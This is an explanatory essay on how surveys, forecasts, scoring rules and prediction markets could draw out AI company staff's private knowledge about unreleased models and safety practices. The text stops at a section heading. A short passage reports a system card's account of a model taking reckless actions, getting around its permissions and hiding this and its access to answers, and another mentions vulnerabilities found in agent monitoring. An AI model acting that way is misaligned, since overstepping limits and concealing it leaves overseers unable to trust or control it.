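# Surveying AI company staff for non-public safety information

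## What staff know before the public does

Surveying AI company staff for non-public safety information means asking employees of frontier AI developers, whatever their role, about things their employers have not published. Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders want to hear from staff because a developer usually finishes a model, tests it and uses it internally some time before announcing anything, and then decides how much to announce.

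People in the field call the in-house use internal deployment, though they define it differently. Some writers reserve the term for systems that only the developer can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject that limit and count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not customers can also use it. Under the narrower definition, a model stops being internally deployed when it goes on sale, even if it still writes code for its successor. The wider definition fits the question of what staff know because they continue to see that work after the model's release, while customers don't.

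Most of what the public learns about a new model comes from its system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety findings. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview runs to page 245 and covers help with chemical and biological weapons, hacking skill, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and a survey of Anthropic's own staff. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders without access to internal models can hardly verify the company's own account in a system card, and that a developer could understate its risks. They still think the incentive to mislead is weak, because published claims leave a written record that regulators can come back to. That seems right about false statements, but a written record protects less well against omissions, which is where staff have the most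 to add.

### Four kinds of private information

Private information, meaning facts known inside a company but not published, comes in roughly four kinds: what unreleased models can do, how they have failed, how the company trains them and keeps them safe, and how the company behaves under pressure.

Of the things staff know before the public, capabilities are the easiest to date. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it to the public on March 14, 2023, as Guzman (2023) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*. For about seven months, OpenAI's staff could know that the next model was a large improvement while nearly everyone else was guessing. OpenAI spent those months evaluating the model, attacking it to find weaknesses and adjusting it, so secrecy doesn't explain all of the gap.

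The delay for o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length in writing before it answers, was longer. Buck estimates it at ten months in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the safety organisation Redwood Research. An OpenAI project known as Q* existed by November 2023, and o1 came out in September 2024. This estimate is less certain than the one for GPT-4 because it treats Q* as an early form of o1.

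The delay was much shorter with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its staff a first version on February 24, 2026 and published the system card six weeks later, on April 7 (Buck rounds this to one month). Before the staff release, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal alignment review, the first time it had done so, because it worried that the model might damage the company's own infrastructure. Outsiders learned of the worry and the review only from the card.

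These three cases are weak evidence of a trend, both because there are so few and because they don't measure the same thing. For GPT-4 and o1 the wait ended when people could use the model, but for Mythos Preview it ended when they could read about it, since Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners for defensive security work. Buck thinks that competition now pushes companies to release models soon after testing them, and he doubts that staff currently hear about capabilities much earlier than well-informed outsiders. He expects the pressure to ease if one company gets well ahead, for instance because its models are speeding up its own research. That company could then keep its best system in-house for longer, when outsiders would have more reason to know about it.

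Safety failures are the second kind of private information, and the Mythos card has examples of these too. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* highlights a passage in which Anthropic wrote that the model had, on rare occasions during testing and early internal use, taken reckless measures to finish a difficult task. Earlier versions had, in rare cases, apparently hidden having done so. Anthropic's case studies include a model covering up a way around its permissions and a model covering up its access to the correct answer. Staff working with the model could notice such failures as they happened. If something went wrong on the first day of internal use, the public heard about it six weeks later.

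Governments will learn of some failures before the public does. According to Charnock and colleagues, California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers must also send the state, but not the public, quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. Companies' own policies do not always require them to notify authorities. For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies whether a written policy obliges them to notify outside authorities when testing shows that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, even if the model is never released. Two companies replied that they had no such policy.

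Training and safety methods stay private longest, because they are commercial secrets as well as safety information. Buck thinks they are the most important thing staff know that outsiders don't. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. The public knows very little about how the leading companies do it, or how they combine safety training with the training that makes models more capable. He ranks secrets about model architecture much lower, because he thinks most of what anyone knows about the risk of misaligned AI doesn't depend on such details. One exception was the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which relate a model's size to the amount of data it should train on. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before Google DeepMind published them, and Buck thinks outsiders could have used them to predict progress.

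Buck reports that some AI company staff he knows changed their minds moderately about misalignment after seeing the secret methods their company uses to train its models and deal with problems. Others say the inside information didn't change their views much.

Staff can see how their company behaves under pressure, including how managers react to evidence that a model is misaligned, who can be trusted, and whether people make good decisions in a hurry. Nobody exactly keeps this secret, but outsiders see little of it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near agreed danger lines. Its recommendations to Google DeepMind note that it is unclear which body inside the company can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Anyone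 can compare the old and new wording of a pledge, but staff may also know what argument preceded the change and whether their colleagues believe the remaining text would stop a launch. They may know this even if nobody wrote it down, so a demand for documents could miss it entirely.

### What one employee can see

No single employee knows all of this. Companies limit what their teams share with one another to some degree, so a person who works on data centres may know no more about an alignment failure than a newspaper reader does. Buck guesses that a technical employee knows more than half of what separates a well-connected outside researcher from the company's chief executive. People in sales or recruitment presumably know less.

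Information spreads less freely between companies than within them. An OpenAI employee has to wait for Anthropic's announcements like everyone else, or rely on gossip. The gossip is sometimes good. Buck says that some companies track rumours about their rivals well, and that he often learns about one company from friends at another. Still, he can think of relatively little that was common knowledge across the leading companies but not public. Most secrets are known within only one company, so a survey of one company's staff will mostly reveal that company's secrets.

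A staff survey also can't reveal weaknesses that no employee has noticed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has since published a risk report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. An outside evaluator may therefore have the closest thing to a view across companies, though it sees only what each company agrees to share.

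### Surveys and their neighbours

A staff survey asks many employees the same questions and reports the answers together, as counts, averages or a spread of estimates. It can show how common a belief or an experience is, which no individual account can. However, the surveyor has to give up most follow-up questions, and needs to know who received the survey as well as who answered it. Buck did something like a small survey when he asked staff he knew what inside access is worth. Their median view was close to his own estimate of 2.5 months' advance knowledge. He doesn't say how many he asked, and he says he would like someone to do a proper survey.

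Anthropic interviewed the people involved in the Mythos Preview gains to find out whether AI assistance had produced them. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic says they confirmed that the advances came without significant help from AI models. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to support in public, because the details are research-sensitive. Anthropic conducted the interviews itself, and readers have to take both the questions and the answers on trust.

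A whistleblower report starts when an employee brings a specific concern, such as a broken law, a breach of the company's safety framework or pressure to suppress a warning, to someone with the power to investigate it. The Future of Life Institute distinguishes a company's whistleblowing policy, the written rules on what people may report, to whom and with what protection, from its whistleblowing function, the people and procedures that receive and investigate reports. Whether the law protects the employee depends on what they disclose and to whom. A survey asks employees questions they can answer without accusing anyone, so it can also collect opinions that wouldn't justify a whistleblower report, such as a belief that the next model's safety tests will go badly.

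When staff sign an open letter, usually under their own names, readers learn that the signers accept its wording but almost nothing about colleagues who didn't sign. Those colleagues may disagree, be afraid to sign or never have seen the letter.

### When the company answers

People easily confuse a staff survey with a questionnaire that a company fills in. The best-known questionnaire of this kind is part of the Future of Life Institute's index, in which a panel of experts grades AI companies on safety. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, calls the questionnaire a survey, but colleagues can share the link and complete it together, and their replies state the company's official position.

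Participation has varied. The table covers Future of Life Institute (2025) (the July edition) and the two editions that followed. Zhipu AI and Z.ai are the same company.

| Edition | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta |
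| July 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

Companies have a reason to take part, since answering is one of the indicators the panel grades. They also have a reason to answer flatteringly, since the panel reads the replies. The December 2025 version had 34 questions, mostly multiple choice: 16 on whistleblowing, 6 on outside testing before release, 3 on internal deployment and 9 on safety practices and teams. Companies could skip any question that was difficult or inconvenient. The whistleblowing part opened with a "Prefer not to answer" option that skipped the whole part, and Future of Life Institute records show that Zhipu AI chose it in July 2025. The instructions also told companies not to share confidential information, because the institute planned to publish every response in full. That rule is sensible for a public scorecard,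 but it means the questionnaire can only bring out private information that a company has decided to make public.

The three questions on internal deployment come close to what an outsider would most like to ask staff. The institute defined broad deployment as many teams having access for normal use, and the Future of Life Institute published the following answers in December 2025:

- Did outside safety tests come before or after broad internal deployment? Three of the five companies answered. One said before, one said after, and one said that only the tests on situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence had come before.
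- What safety testing does the company require for broad internal deployment? Again there were three answers. One company had no formal requirements and another applied the same effort as for public release. OpenAI picked none of the options. It wrote that models which reach, or which it expects to reach, the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, need extra safeguards during development, and that it had no such models.
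- Which safeguards does the company require for internal use? Two companies ticked specific items, such as restricting access to versions of a model without safety training or logging all use for at least 30 days. OpenAI referred back to its previous answer, and a fourth company wrote that its approach was nuanced and depended on the product and the type of harm.

OpenAI's reply leaves unclear what the company required of models below the Critical level, which at the time meant all of its models. A multiple-choice form doesn't allow follow-up questions. In July 2026 the institute recommended, among other things, that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after.

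## Asking staff what they expect instead of what they know

An employee who reveals a company secret on a survey can lose their job, so careful employees leave such questions blank. Surveyors can try to get around this with expectation questions, which ask what respondents think will happen or come to light instead of what they have seen. Answering "Has your company's next model got around its permissions in testing?" requires stating a fact, while answering "How likely is it that your company will report such an incident by the end of next year?" requires only a guess, which anyone could make.

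An answer of 70% means little on its own, because everybody may expect such a report. The surveyor also needs an outsider baseline, meaning the answers comparable people without private information give to the same question. If well-informed outsiders say 30% and staff say 70%, the gap may come from what staff know.

### Ways of putting the question

The simplest expectation question asks for the probability that a specific event will happen by a given date. Once that date passes, the surveyor can check how accurate each forecast was, and can even pay people for accuracy.

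Careless wording can make a dated forecast misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a monthly panel of AI forecasters. In 2025 it asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick each of several descriptions of AI progress as closest to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the fastest description, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who expects 30% of the panel to choose a description answers 30% whether they are barely confident in that figure or certain of it. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected.

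Much of what staff know may never become public, and a dated forecast about it would then never resolve. The surveyor can make the forecast conditional on publication by asking, "If your company publishes the result of this test, how likely is it that the model fails?" The answer might falsely reassure outsiders if the company is more likely to publish good results. Suppose an employee thinks the model has an even chance of failing, and that the company would publish 90% of good results but only 30% of bad ones. The employee should then answer 25%, because most bad results would go unpublished. The surveyor should also ask how likely publication is, and preferably how likely it is after a bad result.

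A vaguer question mentions no specific event: "If outsiders could see everything you have seen about your company's next model, how surprised would they be?" Respondents don't have to say what the surprise would be about, and they can draw on subjects the surveyor didn't think to raise. But the answer can't be scored, and it depends on staff knowing what outsiders already know, which they sometimes misjudge. Buck has heard that while OpenAI kept quiet about how it trained models to reason in writing, it mistakenly assumed that other companies already knew the method. Staff who shared that assumption would have underestimated how surprised outsiders would be.

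The last form is a time-shift question, in which respondents say how far ahead of the public they are, in months.

### Inside access measured in months

Buck's estimate of 2.5 months came from a question of this kind, which he posed in May 2026. He imagined choosing between a crystal ball showing everything he would know *n* months from now and a job at a frontier AI developer, with all the private information that someone in that job normally gets. If all that counted was learning things that help make AI go well, he would be indifferent between the two at *n* = 2.5.

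Asking staff what they expect suits those who can't share what they know. An employee who answers "six months" hasn't named a project, a model or a test result, but surveyors can still compare the answer across companies and years.

Buck reaches his figure by considering how much staff learn early about safety work, model capabilities, and advances in algorithms and architecture. On algorithms, he relies on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These models aren't far behind the closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data, so he infers that the closed companies can't have many decisive secrets. He adds that open-weight developers probably trained their models partly on the outputs of stronger ones, which makes their methods look closer to the closed companies' methods than they are. He also thinks the few algorithmic secrets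 that mattered for safety are now mostly public. One was OpenAI's early knowledge that simply scaling up trial-and-error training on multi-step tasks wouldn't be enough for massive gains in capability.

The 2.5-month estimate also depends on who the outsider is. Buck regularly talks to company researchers and hears industry rumours, and the crystal ball in his question shows rumours as well as publications. The gap between an employee and a civil servant or journalist is presumably longer. If a survey didn't define "outsider", respondents would interpret the question in different ways.

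The amount of progress in a month also varies. Buck notes that two months of information would matter far more if AI began to speed up AI research sharply. Something like this may have started. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published a study of Anthropic based on internal data and staff interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At twice the pace, 2.5 months contain the progress that used to take five, so outsiders could have fallen further behind even if staff answered 2.5 months two years in a row.

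The study also described three unreleased Anthropic models, which had finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. When METR published on November 5, Anthropic's staff could have known about the oldest for more than three months. This fits Buck's prediction that the gap would grow if a company's own models sped up its research, though it doesn't refute his estimate, which covers everything an employee learns and not just one model. He also expects companies to sell more finished applications, in which users can't quite tell what the underlying model is doing. Outsiders would then learn less even if companies released their models promptly.

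Readers of Buck's post raised objections that are hard to capture in a single number. One commenter wrote that people inside a company think about and work on an idea years before they know whether it will succeed. A crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead would miss most of that. Another pointed out that working at a company can also make people worse informed, because staff who are sure they have the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it. A third thought that, on tasks other than coding and agent work, open-weight models lag much further behind than Buck allows, which weakens his argument that companies have few secrets.

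Buck says he isn't very sure of his figure, so it is best to treat it as an informed guess until someone runs the proper survey he asks for. That survey could include new employees, who can still recall what they believed the week before they joined, and former employees, who can say how long the things they knew on their last day took to become public. Both groups could answer largely from memory. The surveyor should collect answers before mentioning the 2.5-month figure, since people tend to stay close to a number they have just heard.

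### What researchers expect companies to keep

Whether the gap grows depends on whether companies will hold back their best systems. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 that covered this question. Seven worked at frontier AI developers and four had done so before. The others were mostly academics, with a few people from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers asked the researchers to suppose that someone builds AI systems that can significantly speed up AI research, and to say whether organisations would deploy these systems or keep them internal.

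Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves and four expected a public release. The other six gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. That count may be higher because it includes people who expected a company to sell a weaker version and keep the strong one. The lower count is safer because it is based on sorting each transcript into a stated category. Claude, an AI model, did the sorting.

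The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help a company's rivals catch up. Ten people mentioned scarce computing power. A former company researcher argued that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries, so a company would gain more by using the model itself than by renting it out. However, ten people thought companies would have to release their models because they need revenue and investors. A current company researcher saw vast incentives to sell to other industries, which AI companies know comparatively little about. The same person thought the US government would step in if a company tried to keep such a system to itself.

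The balance of opinion has held up fairly well so far. A year after the interviews, Anthropic was selling some models and using stronger ones internally, which is closest to the mixed answers. But the interviews are a weak measure of what staff know. The half who expected secrecy includes academics with no inside view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found many of the 25 through papers on self-improving AI, specialist workshops and personal recommendations, so most were already interested in the subject. The question also had no date and named no company, so nobody can score the answers.

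### From a gap to a strength of evidence

When staff and outsiders do answer the same dated question, a little arithmetic shows how much the staff's private information would have to be worth. Suppose that outsiders give an event a 20% chance and staff give it 68%. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For outsiders they are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, and for staff 0.68 / 0.32 = 2.125. Bayes' rule states that the odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the strength of the evidence, so

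strength of evidence = 2.125 / 0.25 = 8.5.

Whatever staff have seen would then be 8.5 times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. An outsider who started at 10% (odds of 0.11) could multiply those odds by 8.5 and get a probability of about 49%.

That is strong evidence to get from a question that asked for no secrets. But the calculation works only if four premises hold:

1. Staff hold private information that bears on the question.
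2. They use that information when they make the forecast.
3. They report the forecast honestly.
4. The gap from the outsider baseline comes from that information and not from some other difference between the groups.

The last premise matters most, because if staff would have been more confident than outsiders even without private information, only part of the gap is evidence. The table holds the staff's reported answer at 68% and varies the answer they would have given with no private information.

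| Staff forecast without private information | Odds | Evidence implied by an answer of 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (same as outsiders) | 0.25 | 8.5 to 1 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 68% | 2.125 | none |

An outsider who can't tell whether the premises hold can also average over the possibilities. If the staff's answer is equally likely to deserve full weight or none, the outsider should move from 20% to 44%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3 to 1.

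### Whether the premises hold

Staff clearly hold private information about some questions. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, reached a different conclusion from the one the public record alone supported. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. An employee who had used those models could have forecast the company's next results better than an equally skilled outsider.

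On other questions, such as those about a competitor's next model, staff know about as much as anyone else. Their private knowledge helps least with broad questions about the distant future. Jurkovic, then an intern at METR, polled the organisation's staff on when AI would be able to do 95% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. More than half put their median date before the end of 2030. He warned that his method wasn't very robust. A commenter objected that people disagree about how hard remote jobs are, and that some think many could be automated already. Answers to such a question reflect those disagreements as much as anything the respondents have seen. The commenter suggested asking instead when AI would substantially speed up AI research.

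Staff can have inside information and still not use it well. According to Buck, ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it. They knew the product better than anybody, so they presumably failed to foresee how the public would take to it. Buck's other example is DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that turned out much better than most people expected. Staff at American AI companies were surprised too, because they had no inside view of DeepSeek. The two cases suggest asking staff about their own company's test results and decisions rather than about public reactions or competitors.

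Honest reporting is harder to check, and staff could shade their answers in either direction. Some may exaggerate. The more sceptical people whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that companies dependent on investors have an incentive to overstate what their systems can do, and an employee with shares has the same incentive. Staff frightened by what they've seen might also exaggerate, to get outsiders to act. Others may be too cautious. Buck finds that the company researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employer would approve of. If they applied the same rule to a forecast, they would move it towards what outsiders already believe, and the gap between staff and outsider forecasts would understate what staff know. A dated question helps a little, since a respondent who keeps exaggerating will eventually have a poor record, provided that someone can link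 the answers over time.

The main rival explanation for a gap is that optimists about AI choose to work at AI companies. In the interviews, researchers at frontier AI developers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A former company researcher attributed this difference to first-hand experience, because people at the companies had seen earlier arguments that progress would stall proved wrong. Others said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the companies. Local culture adds to both effects. One PhD student said that an academic who brings up an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risks being taken for a crackpot, while company researchers said their leaders encourage them to discuss it. Interviews can't separate these explanations, and all of them may be true.

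A survey could partly separate the effect of private information from that of optimism by including control questions, on which staff have no inside knowledge. Suppose staff give odds 8.5 times as high as outsiders do on a question about their own company's next model, and 3 times as high on one about a competitor's. Little or none of the factor of 3 can come from private information. Dividing by it gives 8.5 / 3, or about 2.8, as a better estimate of how much private information raises the odds. This assumes that staff are equally optimistic about their own company and its competitors, but they may be more optimistic about their own.

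### The METR staff poll

The 68% in the example comes from a real poll of staff at METR, which is an evaluator, not an AI company. METR tests models for several developers and sometimes has access before release, so its staff are insiders of a kind. Late in 2025, Nikola Jurkovic posted on the forum LessWrong the results of what he called a very rough poll of his METR colleagues. He had used the forecasting tool Fatebook to ask them how long METR's "50% time horizon" would be by the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours (12 respondents) and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours (10 respondents).

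The time horizon measures task difficulty. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours.

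Jurkovic made the forecasts conditional on METR still reporting something like the same measure, because METR was short of tasks longer than eight hours. His colleagues put the chance that it would still report one at around 60%. The condition probably lowers the forecasts, as in the example of the unpublished test result. METR is least able to report a number when models can do tasks much longer than its longest ones, so the condition excludes some of the futures with the longest horizons.

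A reader calculated from the two averages that the staff's implied median was a bit above 20 hours, and wondered whether that was far above the trend. The longest horizon published at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Horizons would have to double about every five months to reach 16 hours by the end of 2026, and more often than every four months to reach 32 hours. Another reader noted that the latest doubling had taken seven months, although horizons had earlier doubled every four months for a time.

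Private information could explain part of the difference. METR added a result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on December 19, 2025, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives it as 4 hours 49 minutes. A comment that expects this result soon shows that Jurkovic posted his poll before it came out. Starting from nearly five hours, horizons would reach 16 hours within a year even at the slow seven-month pace. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run an evaluation, so some respondents may already have seen preliminary numbers. The poll is hard to interpret as evidence because it is unknown whether they had.

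The Manifold prediction market question *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* provides an outsider baseline. In a copy from about October 2025, traders gave a 22% chance to a horizon of 16 hours or more, compared with the staff's 68%. Most of that gap comes from a difference in deadlines, since the market counted only models released by the end of August and the poll ran to the end of December. Without adjusting for the deadlines, the staff's forecast would imply evidence of about 7.5 to 1. If horizons double every four months, 16 hours in December corresponds to 8 hours in August, which traders gave a 66% chance, so the gap almost disappears. If they double every seven months, it corresponds to about 11 hours, which traders gave roughly a 46% chance, and the implied evidence is about 2.5 to 1. Traders had also not yet seen the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max result.

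The same market soon stopped being a usable baseline. A later copy of its page has a comment quoting the METR poll to the other traders. From then on, the market price included the staff's opinion, so nobody could use it to measure what staff know that outsiders don't. A surveyor therefore has to collect outsiders' answers before publishing the insiders'.

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, after testing it in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports the result as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR notes on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. So the likelier of the two events had arguably happened with more than seven months to spare, but the measure became unreliable at about the threshold the poll asked about. METR had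 also enlarged its task suite and corrected a modelling mistake since the poll, so the number isn't quite on the scale the respondents had in mind.

METR published its next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report by The Information, says the update used a suite with longer tasks and put the best recent models at about a human working week. If that is right and the new measure counts as analogous to the old one, horizons have also passed 32 hours, which METR's staff had given a 29% chance. The staff expected faster progress than the recent trend implied and still seem to have underestimated it, though one outcome can't show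 that a 29% forecast was wrong.

Jurkovic thought the poll's sample was close to representative but perhaps leaned towards colleagues who expect powerful AI soon. About half of the respondents were technical researchers. Twelve colleagues who read the same results and talk to one another also provide much less information than 12 independent people would.

### Do company staff forecast better than outsiders?

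No forecasting panel appears to have shown that AI company staff forecast differently from outsiders. LEAP comes closest to being able to test this, since 20 of its 76 industry respondents work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. In its first three rounds, only 32 of 408 pairwise comparisons (7.8%) between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 5%.

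That result shows agreement, not accuracy. It also covers industry as a whole, so the average could have hidden a distinct view among the 20 company employees. It still counts against the simple view that people in the industry are optimists, at least on LEAP's questions about how AI will spread through work, science and medicine. The interviews by Field and colleagues found a divide, but on the narrower question of whether AI will soon automate AI research. Private information would also help most on that question, because staff see the work every day. The institute plans to score its panellists as questions resolve, and a separate score for the 20 employees would be more useful than another round of forecasts.

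METR's study of Anthropic is the best single case for trusting insiders, because it lets us compare outsiders' expectations with a later measurement. Zvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected AI to be speeding up Anthropic's progress substantially, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic had put its own speedup at 1.5 times or more in a system card six weeks earlier, and METR found a speedup of about 2 times. Zvi wasn't surprised, because people inside the companies had been warning publicly that progress was fast, and he thinks outsiders should have believed them.

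He has a point, but the case is weaker evidence than a scored forecast. Zvi picked it after the result was known, and it is easy to remember the insiders who turned out to be right. METR also based its estimate partly on interviews with Anthropic's staff and data from Anthropic, so it isn't fully independent of the people whose judgement it seems to confirm. Zvi also gave a wide range for the estimate, about 1.3 to 3 times, and the low end would agree with Greenblatt.

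### When a forecast becomes a disclosure

A forecast can give away a secret if it is precise enough. If outsiders put an event at 20% and an employee says 68%, the implied evidence is 8.5 to 1, but the employee might just be optimistic. If the employee says 99%, the implied evidence is nearly 400 to 1, and anyone reading the answer will conclude that the person has seen the result. This ratio measures both how useful the forecast is to an outsider and how much it discloses, so a surveyor can't get useful forecasts without some disclosure.

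How much a forecast reveals depends as much on the event as on the probability. A forecast that some company will announce a model with a horizon above 16 hours this year could hardly embarrass anyone, but a high probability that one named company will announce it in a particular week comes close to leaking a launch date. Several harmless answers can also reveal more when combined. In the METR poll, a reader derived a median from two averages. With a dozen thresholds instead of two, readers could have reconstructed the staff's whole range of expectations.

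Anthropic draws a line between disclosing the size of an effect and disclosing its causes. It let METR publish its estimate that progress had roughly doubled. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the company's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. A staff survey that followed the same line could ask how fast people expect their company's models to improve over the next year, but not which training method they expect to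 bring the improvement. Whether even the first answer would breach a confidentiality agreement is a separate legal question.

Surveyors can limit how much the most extreme answers reveal with little effect on more moderate ones. If the form offers nothing above 90%, an employee who would have said 99% gives implied evidence of 36 to 1 instead of nearly 400, while a colleague who says 68% isn't affected. Publishing only the group's average, rounded to the nearest ten points, turns 68% into 70% and raises the implied evidence from 8.5 to about 9.3, a difference far smaller than the doubt about the premises. However, the cap hides the difference between a strong hunch and near-certainty, and outsiders would most want to hear from an employee who is nearly certain that something will go wrong.

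## Rewarding honest answers that cannot be checked

Surveyors can do more about honest reporting than about the other premises. One way is to pay respondents so that an honest answer earns more, on average, than any other. The method of payment depends on whether anyone will ever learn the right answer.

### Forecasts that someone can check later

Suppose an employee thinks there is a 70% chance that her company will report a serious safety incident by the end of next year. If the survey pays her a dollar times the probability she gave to the actual outcome, an honest answer earns her 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 58 cents on average, while answering 100% earns her 70 cents. Anyone who thought an incident report even slightly more likely than not would also do best by answering 100%.

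A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a score. The rule is proper if nobody can expect a higher score by stating something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if the honest answer is the only one that does best. The best-known strictly proper rule is the quadratic or Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A low Brier score is good. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, use a version in which high scores are good. For a stated probability *y*:

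- score if the event happens = 2*y* − *y*²
- score if it doesn't = 1 − *y*²

The table shows what the employee who believes 70% can expect from different answers.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

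Witkowski and Parkes show that someone who believes *p* and states *y* loses (*p* − *y*)² on average compared with stating *p*. Being 20 percentage points too high or too low means an average loss of 0.04.

That formula also has only a small penalty for small departures from the truth. If a perfect score pays $100, an employee who believes 70% but reports 60% loses one dollar on average. Buck found company researchers who tell outsiders only what their employer would approve of, and they would hardly notice that loss. The proof also assumes that people care only about their average winnings. A respondent who dislikes risk has a reason to move her answer towards 50%, which pays $75 whatever happens.

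### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 20 cents means that traders collectively consider the event about 20% likely. An employee who puts it at 68% because of something she has seen at work values each contract at 68 cents, so she expects to make 48 cents on the first one she buys. She keeps buying, which pushes the price up, until it reaches her estimate or she has staked as much as she dares. Someone who knows only what the price already reflects expects to make nothing and has no reason to trade. A survey that pays everyone for accuracy spends most of its money on things the surveyor already knew, whereas a market pays only for information that the price doesn't already reflect.

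An operator can get the same effect directly from a scoring rule. Whoever changes the current probability receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one. With the quadratic score, moving the probability from 20% to 68% earns about 0.54 if the event happens and loses about 0.42 if it doesn't. A trader who believes 68% expects to gain about 0.23 from the move, which is the square of the 0.48 gap. A trader who agrees with the current probability gains nothing by changing it.

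Companies including Google have run markets like this for their own staff. Outsiders could use one to learn what AI company staff know, but managers could also watch the price change with every trade. Outsiders who suspect that insiders are trading may leave, because they would lose to them on average. The insiders would then have nobody to win money from unless the operator subsidised the market. Staff who trade on what they learned at work may also break company rules or the law.

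### Questions that nobody can score

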